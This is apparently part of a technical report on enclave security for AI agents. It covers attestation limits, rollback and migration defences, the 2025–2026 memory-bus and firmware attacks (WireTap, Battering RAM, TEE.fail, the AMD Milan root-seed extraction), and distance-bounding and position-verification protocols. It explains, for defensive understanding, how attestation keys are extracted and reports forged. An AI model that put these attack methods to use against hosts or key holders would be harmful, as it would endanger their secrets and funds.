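A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is secure. If an agent contains a hidden back door, the hardware will accurately report the measurement of that version. An attacker can also exploit an ordinary programming error by sending the agent malicious input through its normal interface. A report covers the software as it started, so an attestation made before the break-in does not reveal it, and a later one may show the same measurement.

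The hardware measures the compiled program, so an owner who has read the source code still has to check that the two match. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025), which describes a system from the company Phala Network for running programs in enclaves, points out that developers could publish one version and run another. A corrupted compiler could also insert something that isn't in the source. Reproducible builds help with the first problem, since anyone can compile the published source and check that the result is identical to the program in the enclave. They don't help if everyone's compiler is corrupted in the same way.

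Attestation doesn't guarantee that the agent's inputs are true either. The host controls the disks, the network connection and most devices. The virtual machine can check some of the information the host supplies, such as the processor's features, but it generally can't check data from devices. Encryption protects a price on its way from an exchange to the agent, but it doesn't help if the exchange sends a false one. Even the time may come from the host. Recent AMD processors offer an optional clock that the hypervisor can't skew. An agent with a deadline, like Wilhelm's shopping agent, would need to know whether that clock is on, but the attestation report doesn't directly show this.

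The report also does not guarantee that the program will keep running. The host can stop the virtual machine a second after the owner releases the wallet key, or pause it whenever a trade would be profitable.

Finally, the report does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between what attestation proves and what users need. Processor makers assume that nobody is tampering with the running hardware, yet a genuine processor in an attacker's workshop produces as valid a report as one in a guarded data centre. An SEV-SNP report can identify the individual chip but not the building it is in, and a cloud company can choose a kind of signing key that hides even the chip's identity. The problem is worst for people who use a service that someone else runs. For example, an online bank knows which cloud company it rents from,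 but its customers have no cryptographic way to check.

### When the host restores an old state

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a program that needs to keep data has to store it outside the enclave, on a disk that the host controls. Sealing keeps the host from reading or altering the stored data, but not from returning an older version, which is also validly sealed.

Angel and colleagues give the example of the messaging service Signal, whose users can back up secret keys under a short PIN. The backup service runs in enclaves and stores a count of wrong guesses. A cloud company could keep guessing by giving the enclaves an earlier count after a restart, as on the phones and PCs described earlier.

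The usual defence is again a monotonic counter, and SGX gives each enclave up to 256 of them. Suppose an agent has spent $40 and seals a file that contains "$40" and the counter's current value, 7. After spending another $50, it raises the counter to 8 and seals a new file with "$90" and 8. If the host later returns the first file, the agent sees that the file contains 7 but the counter is at 8, and refuses to continue.

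A power cut can make an honest host look like an attacker. If the counter reaches 8 but the power fails before the program saves the new file, the host has only the file marked 7. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the program cannot distinguish this crash from an attack. Angel and colleagues instead have the program save the new file before raising the counter. A crash between the two steps then leaves the file exactly one ahead of the counter, and the program can finish the interrupted step when it restarts. The agent must not send the payment until the counter has gone up, for the same reason that Wilhelm's agent had to record its visit before it released a card number.

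SGX's counters are slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments a second, and Sommer and colleagues cite findings that the counters can wear out within days. Virtual machines on SEV-SNP and TDX have no such counters, so something outside the machine has to keep track of their latest state.

Nimble uses small programs called endorsers as outside witnesses, each running in its own enclave. Each endorser keeps a digest of the latest state in memory. When an agent restarts, it sends a fresh random number, and the endorsers sign that number together with the digest. The host can't reuse an old answer because the random number would be wrong, and the endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier state. An endorser that crashes loses its digest, so the agent relies on signatures from a quorum, a large enough share of the group. Requests took about 3 milliseconds when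 Nimble kept its records in memory, and about 30 milliseconds for writes to storage in several regions. The cloud company also runs the endorsers, so the scheme's security depends on the company's enclaves. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks.

CVM-Store saves time by confirming writes with an outside counter in batches. The host can undo any writes not yet confirmed, which is at most one batch in the stricter mode and two in the faster one. That may be acceptable for a log or a training checkpoint. An agent with a spending limit should wait for confirmation before every payment, or a well-timed restart would erase its last few payments from its records.

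Strict counters also hinder honest owners who want to restore a backup after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes allowing rollbacks that a policy authorises and recording each one in a tamper-evident log.

### Moving to another machine

An agent that runs for years will outlast the server it started on. SGX derives its sealing keys from a secret in each processor, so the same program on a different machine gets a different key and can't read the files it sealed on the first. This helps against theft, but an agent that seals its data to only one chip will lose its memory when that chip fails.

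The counters are also tied to the machine. Alder and colleagues showed that an earlier method for moving enclaves was unsafe for some payment systems because it left the counters behind. The old machine's counter would still match an old sealed file, so two copies of the same program could run with different balances. A permanent mark on the old machine would prevent this, but it would also stop the program from ever moving back. They instead use a migration enclave on each machine to move the program's stored state and counters together.

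AMD handles migration through a migration agent, which is itself an SEV-SNP virtual machine on the same server. The agent decides which machines the virtual machines it manages may move to, and it checks the migration agent at the destination before sending anything. Each virtual machine's attestation report includes information about its migration agent, because the owner has to trust that program too.

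Dstack uses a separate key service so that a program's data isn't tied to one chip. The service derives each program's keys from its own root key and the program's identifier. When the program starts on a new machine, the service checks the machine's attestation against lists of approved code and approved machines, and releases the keys only if both are approved. The program can therefore move off hardware that has failed or turned out to be vulnerable, even to another maker's processor.

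The root key becomes the most valuable secret in the system. If every computer in the key service holds a full copy, the service can continue with only one of them, but one break-in exposes the data of every program. Dstack can instead split the key so that a set number of computers have to cooperate, much as Wilhelm proposed for escrow agencies. This protects the key better but makes the service easier to interrupt. Moving a program to a new machine also reopens the rollback problem, because the new machine has no counter to compare with the program's files. Dstack leaves developers to add counters themselves, and they will need an outside record of the latest value.

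Whoever controls the approved lists therefore decides where a program may run. In dstack the lists are in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, and a contract might require several people's signatures before it approves a new version or a new machine. In simpler systems the owner decides each time. CVM-Store's virtual machines generate a new key whenever they start, so the owner has to check the attestation and supply the storage keys again after every restart or move. The counter service rejects clones and restored copies. An agent whose owner is unavailable can't restart this way and has to rely on a key service that follows rules set in advance. If that service rejects every available machine, the agent's data stays encrypted. The service can restrict the agent to particular processors, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show which country they are in.

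## What have recent attacks done to trust in enclaves?

Enclave makers assume that nobody tampers with a server's hardware while it runs. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke enclaves through such tampering, one of them with a circuit board costing less than 50 euros. In 2026, two other researchers extracted the secret that attestation relies on in one AMD processor family, without touching the hardware. These attacks matter most to owners who use enclaves to protect against a possibly dishonest host.

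### What repeated ciphertext gives away

Current server processors from Intel and AMD use deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted form (ciphertext), as in the earlier example of "buy" and "hold". Anyone who can watch the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules, can therefore tell without the key when a value at an address repeats.

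Suppose an agent always uses the same encrypted memory cell for the digit it is working on. It first handles a public order number, 2081, and an observer who knows that number sees the ciphertexts K, R, D and W, which reveals the ciphertext for each digit. When the agent later handles its secret PIN, the observer sees D, W, W and K, so the PIN must be 8112. A stronger cipher would not have prevented this. AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit keys after its Milan generation, but equal data in the same cell still gives equal ciphertext.

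Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes can take too many values for anyone to compile a dictionary of them all, so the method works only on data that takes few different values. Cryptographic software often produces such data. When it signs a message, it typically uses the private key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. An observer who can recognise the entries can work out the key.

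Constant-time code, the usual defence against side channels, takes the same time and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is, so its timing reveals nothing about the secret. But *Obelix* (2025) points out that such code is particularly vulnerable to an observer who compares ciphertexts.

### Why the first version of SGX resisted

The original SGX, which Intel built for desktop and laptop processors, mixed a fresh number into the encryption at every write. The digit 8 would have looked different each time, so the observer's dictionary would have been useless. But the processor had to keep track of these numbers and check that nobody had restored old ones. It stored most of them in ordinary memory, in a tree whose top level stayed inside the chip.

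*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree on servers. Each extra level lets the processor protect eight times as much memory, but takes up some of that memory and slows the processor with more reads. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that the redesign raised the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The old design would have needed about four more levels to protect that much.

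Intel set out what the change cost in security:

| Attacker | Property of the memory | Original SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the machine | Secrecy, integrity and protection against replay | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tampering with the hardware | Secrecy | Yes | Partly |
| Someone tampering with the hardware | Integrity | Yes | No |
| Someone tampering with the hardware | Protection against replay | Yes | No |

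The memory encryption keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not from someone who watches the bus while the data changes.

The original SGX was also vulnerable to an attacker who could watch the memory bus. Processors send memory addresses unencrypted, and fresh encryption of the data does not hide them. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used these addresses to learn in detail which parts of its memory an enclave was using. The equipment cost about $170,000, however, so companies that relied on enclaves could argue that only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks.

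### WireTap

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. They placed an interposer between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, they built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

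Whoever holds that key can sign a report about any program, including one that runs outside an enclave, where its operator can read everything, and the owner's checks would all succeed. According to SC Media, an attacker could use a stolen key to enter Phala and Secret, two networks that run confidential smart contracts in enclaves.

The interposer only listened. It changed nothing in memory, so a check on the integrity of the memory would not have detected it.

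### Battering RAM

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, working with colleagues at Lübeck, developed a more active attack called Battering RAM. It grew out of their 2024 attack BadRAM, which SecurityWeek says needed only $10 of equipment. In BadRAM, a memory module reported twice its real size, so two addresses led to the same physical location, which is known as aliasing. A processor protects an enclave's memory by checking addresses, and those checks offer little protection if a second, unguarded address leads to the same data.

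Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. AMD's firmware now looks for aliases when the machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether it completed the check. This check works only if the memory layout stays the same after start-up, but Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during the check and introduces the aliases later.

KU Leuven puts the cost of the board at less than 50 euros. Like WireTap, it works only with DDR4 memory, but it affects AMD processors as well as Intel ones. On Intel processors, the researchers could read and write memory that SGX protects, which also puts the attestation keys at risk. On AMD processors, the attack can compromise the secrecy and integrity of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. That undermines SEV-SNP's central guarantee, that a program reads back either the value it last wrote or an error. An agent that keeps a record of its spending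 in memory depends on this guarantee.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025 the group behind WireTap extended its method to DDR5, the memory used in the newest servers. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors.

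Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to have also compromised the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel requirement is a real obstacle for an outsider but not for the host, who chose and installed the operating system.

On the Intel machines, the researchers needed to observe only one signing operation to extract the key that Intel's enclave uses to certify the keys that sign reports. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, so the researchers could forge reports for either. The machine had all its updates, and its Intel attestation status was "UpToDate", the fully trusted rating.

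Chuang and colleagues then tried the forged reports on systems in use, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet relies on TDX to keep its server operators from interfering. They showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

The forged reports also defeated the protection of every application that relies on Phala's dstack. The researchers could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran a language-model service with no protection, and it still passed the check for NVIDIA's confidential mode. They did not have to break the GPU, because its report was genuine and the accompanying report from the main processor was forged.

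All of Secret's validators (the computers that check its transactions) share one master key. The researchers took a single node's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key, which exposed confidential data across the whole network. They did not attack Intel's attestation keys, so better protection for those keys would not have prevented this. Giving every drone in a fleet the same key would be the same mistake.

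The results on AMD were narrower. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where the interposer can observe them, but AMD's Secure Processor holds its signing key elsewhere. The researchers did not forge AMD attestation reports, but they did extract signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though the program used constant-time code from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library. Zen 5's ciphertext hiding, an option that hides encrypted data from the hypervisor, did not help because it has no effect on someone who reads the wires to memory. An AI agent's wallet key is also a signing key, so the host of such a machine may be able to steal it even when the attestation is genuine.

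### What Intel and AMD replied

Neither maker disputed the findings. AMD responded to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In both cases it said it plans no mitigations because the attacks fall outside its published threat model for SEV-SNP.

Intel (2025) took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and decided not to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), extended this position to DDR5 and named the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel also pointed out that its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can check memory integrity cryptographically, which gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The check doesn't solve the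 problem that TEE.fail exploits, because listening to memory traffic changes nothing that the check could detect. Intel has told the researchers that it can't replace the encryption method on existing chips through a microcode update.

Intel and AMD have a fair point about the threat model. Intel conceded the loss of protection in 2021, and AMD's design documents also exclude attacks on a running machine's memory wiring. Anyone who read these documents knew they had to trust whoever held the hardware.

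The maker's guarantee applies only if the operator can be trusted with the hardware, but many users of enclaves did not build on that basis. Chuang and colleagues observe that blockchain networks often let any machine join if it presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. These networks use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. This gap existed before 2025, but the recent attacks cut the cost of exploiting it from $170,000 in 2020 to less than $1,000.

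The makers sometimes repair flaws that they regard as out of scope. In late 2025 AMD released firmware for several generations of its server processors to address a flaw that let an attacker run code in the SEV firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the release as an extra layer of defence against an attack outside the threat model. The response to TEE.fail differed for practical reasons as much as principled ones, since firmware could help against the SEV flaw but not against TEE.fail.

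### Attacks that need no interposer

AMD's threat model does cover a malicious hypervisor, and researchers have broken SEV-SNP that way too. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt data the attacker has picked and compares the result with other ciphertext. The attack leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and users' passwords. Asad and colleagues consider this type of channel closed to the hypervisor on processors with ciphertext hiding switched on. AMD also lets an owner forbid the commands for relocating memory pages, which some earlier attacks abused.

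The same three researchers published the Fabricked attack in 2026. In AMD's threat model, the motherboard's start-up firmware is untrusted because the cloud company controls it. Yet AMD relied on that firmware to lock the settings that control how data travels between the processor and its memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host could leave the settings open, read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

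A maker can usually repair such a flaw with an update. AMD, for example, raises the firmware's version number, and owners then refuse reports from earlier versions. The repair works only if the owner can reliably check the version remotely, and that check depends on one secret in each chip.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

The secret fused into each AMD chip is called the root seed. The chip hashes it repeatedly, and the number of rounds depends on the firmware's version number *v*, which runs from 0 to 255:

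value for version *v* = the root seed, hashed 255 − *v* times

The chip derives its signing key from this value, repeating the process for each layer of its firmware. Firmware version 8 gets the result of 247 rounds of hashing, and version 7 gets the result of 248. An attacker who takes over version 8 can hash its value once more to get version 7's. Reversing the hash is impractical, so a chip with old firmware cannot pass as an updated one.

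All of this depends on keeping the root seed secret, since the seed is the value for version 255 and every other value is derived from it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the seed from the EPYC 7413, a processor in AMD's Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP.

Their attack combines two weaknesses. The first is a flaw in how Milan's permanent start-up code handles encrypted firmware, which let Shen and Qin run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 with few details, and that year it changed the firmware and raised its version number. It could not change the start-up code, which is part of the silicon, and Milan chips still accept the old firmware. This flaw alone is tolerable because it gives the attacker only the keys of an obsolete firmware version, and a careful owner rejects that version.

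The second weakness removed that limit. The chip prevents firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but Shen and Qin found that firmware can still write to them. They exploited this in two independent ways, each of which gave them the seed.

Anyone who has a chip's seed can sign a valid report from that chip for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. Suppose AMD publishes version 9 next year to repair a new flaw, and a program's owner requires it. The compromised machine can report that it runs version 9 while running something else, or while running the owner's program with no protection. AMD's online service will supply a certificate for that chip and version, and the signature will match. Updates cannot repair this, because the chip derives the key for every future version from the same permanent seed. The chip also remains compromised if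 its holder sells it.

A team including Robert Buhren had already obtained such seeds in 2021, from three generations of AMD processors, by disturbing the chip's voltage, which usually requires opening the server's case. Shen and Qin needed administrator control of the server and the ability to change its stored firmware, which is often possible through the server's remote management system. Locks and cameras in the data centre do not prevent this attack. A cloud company has both of the powers it requires, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from someone who has them.

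Shen and Qin reported the first step of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. On 29 April, AMD answered that its internal expert saw no need for action because the second step depends on the first, which exploits a known vulnerability. In May, AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which calls the first step "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it is not possible on modern firmware.

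That is true of a Milan server whose administrator keeps the firmware up to date, but here the administrator is the adversary and can reinstall the old firmware. AMD's 2021 repair worked because a remote owner could tell old firmware from new, and the second weakness makes that impossible. AMD's reply therefore doesn't answer the attack for an owner who relies on attestation.

An owner can still refuse Milan processors, because AMD certifies each processor family with a separate intermediate key, which lets a verifier tell which family a report comes from. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first step of the attack. Shen and Qin tested the second step only on Milan. The remedies they propose, such as write protection for the fuses, are mainly for future chips.

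### When the machine's holder is the adversary

Defenders of enclaves reply that these attacks require possession of the machine or extensive control over it. This is a good answer for many attackers, because neither another customer on the same server nor a hacker who breaks into a cloud company over the internet can fit an interposer. The answer is weaker for the Milan attack, which an intruder with full administrator rights could attempt remotely.

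Guarded data centres reduce the risk further. Asad and colleagues argue that the memory-bus attacks confirm the makers' decision to exclude physical attacks and leave protection against them to whoever houses the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls checking which organisation manages a machine an indirect but effective defence until the hardware improves. This works if the organisation is honest, since guards and access logs can deter a dishonest employee or visitor, but it offers little protection against the organisation itself. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is, so since the attacks several blockchain networks have begun to ask for evidence of its location or to accept only listed processors.

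A guarded machine may also have been kept somewhere less secure before. Sakurai's proposal excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain, and suggests that organisations reset a machine's attestation secrets when they install it. This can work on Intel servers with several processors, which generate their shared root keys at random during setup. Milan's root seed can't be reset this way.

New memory encryption would address the cause of WireTap and TEE.fail, but it requires new processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix, and notes that performance was one reason Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted these attacks. Chuang and colleagues expect memory-bus attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future and call for research into encryption that produces fresh ciphertext at every write and is fast enough for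 a terabyte of memory.

None of these replies helps an owner whose adversary holds the machine, such as a dishonest merchant, the captor of a drone or an anonymous operator in an open network. These adversaries choose the operating system, and nobody guards the hardware against them. Keeping the firmware up to date doesn't help either, since TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines.

The owner can still limit what an attacker learns from one compromised machine. Secret would have lost much less if its validators had not shared a master key. If a key is split among hosts that are unlikely to cooperate, an attacker has to compromise several machines to get it. The owner can also choose hardware designed to resist attacks by whoever holds it, such as a sealed module with a tamper-detecting mesh and battery-powered erasure. These modules are far too small to run a large AI model, but they can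 keep an agent's wallet key while the agent itself runs in an enclave.

This arrangement keeps the host from copying the key, but a host that has broken into the enclave can still pose as the agent and send payment requests to the module. The module therefore has to enforce the spending limit itself, using a counter inside its own seal and rules that the agent can't change.

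## How can a device prove where it is?

Attestation doesn't reveal where a device is, so its owner has to check that separately. Timing the device's reply works better than asking for its position, because whoever holds the device can often influence the position it reports. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that replies promptly must be near.

### How a prompt reply limits distance

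Suppose a verifier sends a question and receives the reply *t* seconds later. The signal has gone there and back in that time, so the distance *d* to the device satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

where *v* is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in ordinary optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the device within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres. Radio waves in air travel at almost the full speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. A timing error of one nanosecond therefore changes the result by 15 centimetres, half of 30, because the signal covers the distance twice.

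The verifier has to choose *v* cautiously, because someone who wants a distant device to look near might connect it by radio, or by hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through a gap instead of glass. The 10-millisecond reply could then have come from up to 1,500 kilometres away.

Any time the verifier allows for computation also loosens the limit on distance. If an honest device needs a microsecond to compute its reply, a cheating device that can do it instantly may be 150 metres further away. *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre-computation* recommends giving the device almost nothing to compute, because an attacker could otherwise overclock it (run it faster than its maker intended) and use the time saved to answer from further away. Computing a digital signature takes much too long for checks at close range.

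### One bit at a time

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper they had presented the year before, solved this by separating the part that has to be fast from the part that can be slow:

1. The device picks *n* random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, which is a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit as a challenge and starts a clock.
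3. The device immediately replies with one bit. This is its own next bit if the challenge was 0, and the opposite if the challenge was 1. The verifier stops the clock.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the device has used all *n* bits.
5. With no time limit, the device reveals its bits and signs the list of all challenges and replies.
6. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies, the signature and the times.

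If the device's bits are 0110 and the challenges are 1011, the correct replies are 1101. An impostor near the verifier who doesn't know the device's bits must guess each reply and has a one in two chance of being right. The chance of guessing all n replies correctly is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20.

The commitment stops a distant device from sending arbitrary replies early and later choosing bits that make them correct. The signature ties the replies to a particular private key.

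Radio noise is a problem here because one wrongly received bit makes the device's signed list differ from the verifier's. Hancke and Kuhn, in *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, designed an alternative for small radio tags, such as those in access cards. The tag and the verifier share a key and use it to calculate two rows of bits in advance. Each challenge selects a row, and the tag replies with the next bit from that row. Because the protocol has no final signature, the verifier can accept a few errors. But an intruder can question the tag beforehand and learn one row. The verifier asks for that row about half the time, and a guess is right half of the remaining time, so the intruder's chance per round rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Reducing the overall chance to one in a million then takes 48 rounds instead of 20.

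### Cheating on distance

A relay attack passes messages between a verifier and a distant device so the device seems near. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on chip-and-PIN bank cards, cars with keyless entry and Google's phone wallet. The card, car key or phone was genuine, and the attackers did not have to break its encryption. The designers had assumed that a correct answer meant the device was close by.

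*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the standard definitions of the frauds that a distance check has to resist. In impersonation fraud, a lone cheat pretends to be someone else's device, and ordinary authentication with a key deals with that. The other three concern distance:

| Fraud | Who cheats | Main defence | What the defence assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A dishonest device, far away and alone | Each reply depends on a fresh challenge | The device cannot predict the challenges or gain time by computing faster |
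| Relay ("mafia") fraud | An intruder between the verifier and an honest, distant device | The verifier times replies that only the device can work out | The device keeps its secrets |
| Fraud with the device's help ("terrorist fraud") | A dishonest, distant device and an accomplice near the verifier | Giving an accomplice the replies would also give away the device's long-term key | The device's holder will not share that key |

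Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't stop a dishonest device from helping an accomplice fake the device's location. The device could give the accomplice the random bits for one session, which could not be used again, and sign the list from far away. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) lists several general techniques against relaying and finds that only isolation, which cuts the device off from outside contact during the check, protects against all three distance frauds. But isolation needs someone trustworthy on site, which a remote owner doesn't have.

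As long as a device's seal holds, its host can only relay messages, like the intruder in relay fraud. The host can attempt fraud with the device's help only after extracting secrets from the chip.

### Several landmarks

One verifier can only place a device somewhere inside a circle. With several trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, each gives a circle, and the device must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works over the internet: each landmark sends a challenge, the device signs it with a private key that no other device has, and the landmark times the reply.

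Suppose a landmark in London gets its reply in 6 milliseconds and one in Berlin gets its reply in 8. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the device is within 900 kilometres of London and 1,200 kilometres of Berlin. It could be in Amsterdam or Paris, but not in Madrid or Warsaw, which are both more than 900 kilometres from London.

Delay can show that a device is near but not that it is far, because a device can wait before replying but can't reply to a challenge that hasn't arrived. If the London reply takes 80 milliseconds, the circle has a radius of 12,000 kilometres, and the device could be anywhere inside it, including London. An owner who wants to keep an agent out of a country therefore can't rely on slow replies to landmarks there. The owner needs a reply to a landmark elsewhere that is fast enough to rule the country out.

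O'Gara and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the check can assume a device is in a forbidden place when the measurements cannot rule it out. This is safe, but an honest device will fail when the network is congested or someone floods the landmarks with traffic. Passing the check also shows only where the device was at that moment, so the landmarks have to repeat it.

Internet cables seldom run in straight lines, and other traffic delays messages, so circles based on the speed of light are often too large to be useful. Many location methods instead use typical delays. Some apply a fixed ratio between delay and distance, and others use past measurements to estimate the most likely position. These methods locate honest devices more accurately but lose the physical guarantee. A host that rents a private line faster than the ordinary internet will look nearer than it is, and a host that adds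 suitable delays may mislead a method that treats a slow reply as evidence of distance. If the landmarks rely only on the speed of light, neither trick can exclude the device's true position from the overlap of the circles.

The landmarks must also be reliable. An attacker who alters a landmark's clock can make a distant device appear close. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements, and they describe a published protocol that still works when some landmarks are compromised.

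### Why colluding devices can defeat a classical check

All these checks depend on a key. In 2009, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues asked in *Position Based Cryptography* whether a device's position could serve as its only credential. One of their examples is a message from the Pentagon that only someone at the US military base in South Korea can read, so an enemy elsewhere would learn nothing from it, even with the base's stolen keys.

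They assumed that the verifiers surround the claimed position, know the exact time and can coordinate in secret, and that the cheats may also coordinate in secret and have identical copies of the device. They proved that no protocol can verify a position under these conditions. This holds no matter how much computing power the verifiers have, and even if cryptographic assumptions limit the cheats' computing power.

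A case with two verifiers on a line, 600 kilometres apart, shows why. A device claims to be halfway between them, one millisecond from each at the speed of light. Both verifiers send a message at time 0. An honest device would receive both at 1.0 milliseconds, and its reply would reach the verifiers at 2.0 milliseconds.

Two helpers are positioned one on each side of the empty halfway point, each 0.3 milliseconds from it. Each helper receives the nearer verifier's message at 0.7 milliseconds and forwards a copy to the other helper, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. At 1.3 milliseconds both helpers have both messages and can work out the correct reply. This is 0.3 milliseconds later than the honest device would have had them, but each helper is 0.3 milliseconds closer to its verifier, so the replies arrive at exactly 2.0 milliseconds.

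The general proof places one helper on the line between each verifier and the claimed position, with all the helpers equally far from that position. Each helper runs an exact copy of the honest device's program, delayed by the time that its shorter distance to its verifier saves. The verifiers receive the same messages at the same times as they would from an honest device, so they cannot tell the two cases apart. For each verifier added, the cheats need at most one more helper.

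A classical check can still show that someone is in the wider area, but not that anyone is at the claimed position. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* that the helpers also have to reply in time, which limits where they can be. With two verifiers and symmetrical timing, they must be inside an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around both verifiers.

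The proof also assumes that the helpers have everything the honest device has. Chandran and colleagues mention that verifiers could avoid the problem by giving every future user tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and can't be cloned. The helpers could not then work out the replies. Distance bounding with a sealed chip takes this approach, so the location check is only as secure as the chip.

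### Limited storage

Chandran and colleagues found a way to verify a device's position without a secret in the device, assuming that cheats can't store everything they receive. In the simplest version, one verifier broadcasts a very long stream of random bits. A second verifier, on the other side of the claimed position, sends a short key that picks out certain bits of the stream. The verifiers time the two signals to meet at the claimed position, where a device can read the selected bits as they pass and send them back.

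A helper on the first verifier's side sees the stream before the key arrives, so it doesn't know which bits to keep. A helper on the other side gets the key early but receives the stream too late to reply in time. Suppose the first helper can store half of the stream and the key selects 100 bits. The helper has about half of these and has to guess the rest, so it has a 3/4 chance of getting each bit right and less than a one in a trillion chance of getting all 100 right.

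To verify a position in three dimensions, Chandran and colleagues use four verifiers and several streams. The verifiers don't have to store the streams, because they agree on the final answer in advance and broadcast correction values that let an honest device compute it. A related protocol gives a secret key only to a device at the right place. An owner could in principle use that key to send an agent's secrets to a device there.

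The weak point is the assumption that well-equipped opponents cannot record the stream from which the honest device picks its bits. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) calls this setting hard to justify in practice. The proofs also assume that the cheats do not compute joint functions of several incoming streams. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues) showed that a proof without this restriction would also solve a long-open problem about how much parties must communicate to compute something together, so such a proof is unlikely to be easy.

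### Quantum messages

The helpers in the 2009 proof keep one copy of each message and forward another. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, which suggests that using quantum messages is another way around the theorem.

Buhrman and colleagues describe a simple scheme. One verifier sends a single photon whose polarisation encodes a bit, using one of two settings. Measuring the photon with the right setting reveals the bit, but the wrong setting gives a random result and destroys the original. The other verifier sends the name of the setting, timed to arrive with the photon. The device measures the photon and immediately sends the bit to both verifiers.

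A helper who intercepts the photon doesn't yet know the setting, so measuring it immediately will probably spoil the bit. Waiting for the setting makes the reply to the far verifier late, and forwarding the photon to the other helper makes the reply to the near verifier late. To reply to both on time, the helper would need to keep the photon and also forward it.

This reasoning fails if the helpers share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked however far apart they are. With these particles and ordinary messages, the helpers can transfer quantum states between them without waiting for each other's answers. Buhrman and colleagues proved that helpers with enough entanglement can defeat any position check, quantum or not. Several earlier schemes had failed in this way. Adrian Kent had considered such schemes in 2002 under the name "quantum tagging", and he and his colleagues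 later broke their own simple versions. Another group had published a security proof that relied on the unstated assumption that the helpers had no entanglement.

Helpers who share no entanglement at the start of a round pass it with a probability of at most about 0.89. Repeating the round about 120 times reduces their chance of passing every round to about one in a million. This assumes that they start each round without entanglement, so they cannot create some in one round and save it for the next. Buhrman and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unrealistic and treat it as a first step.

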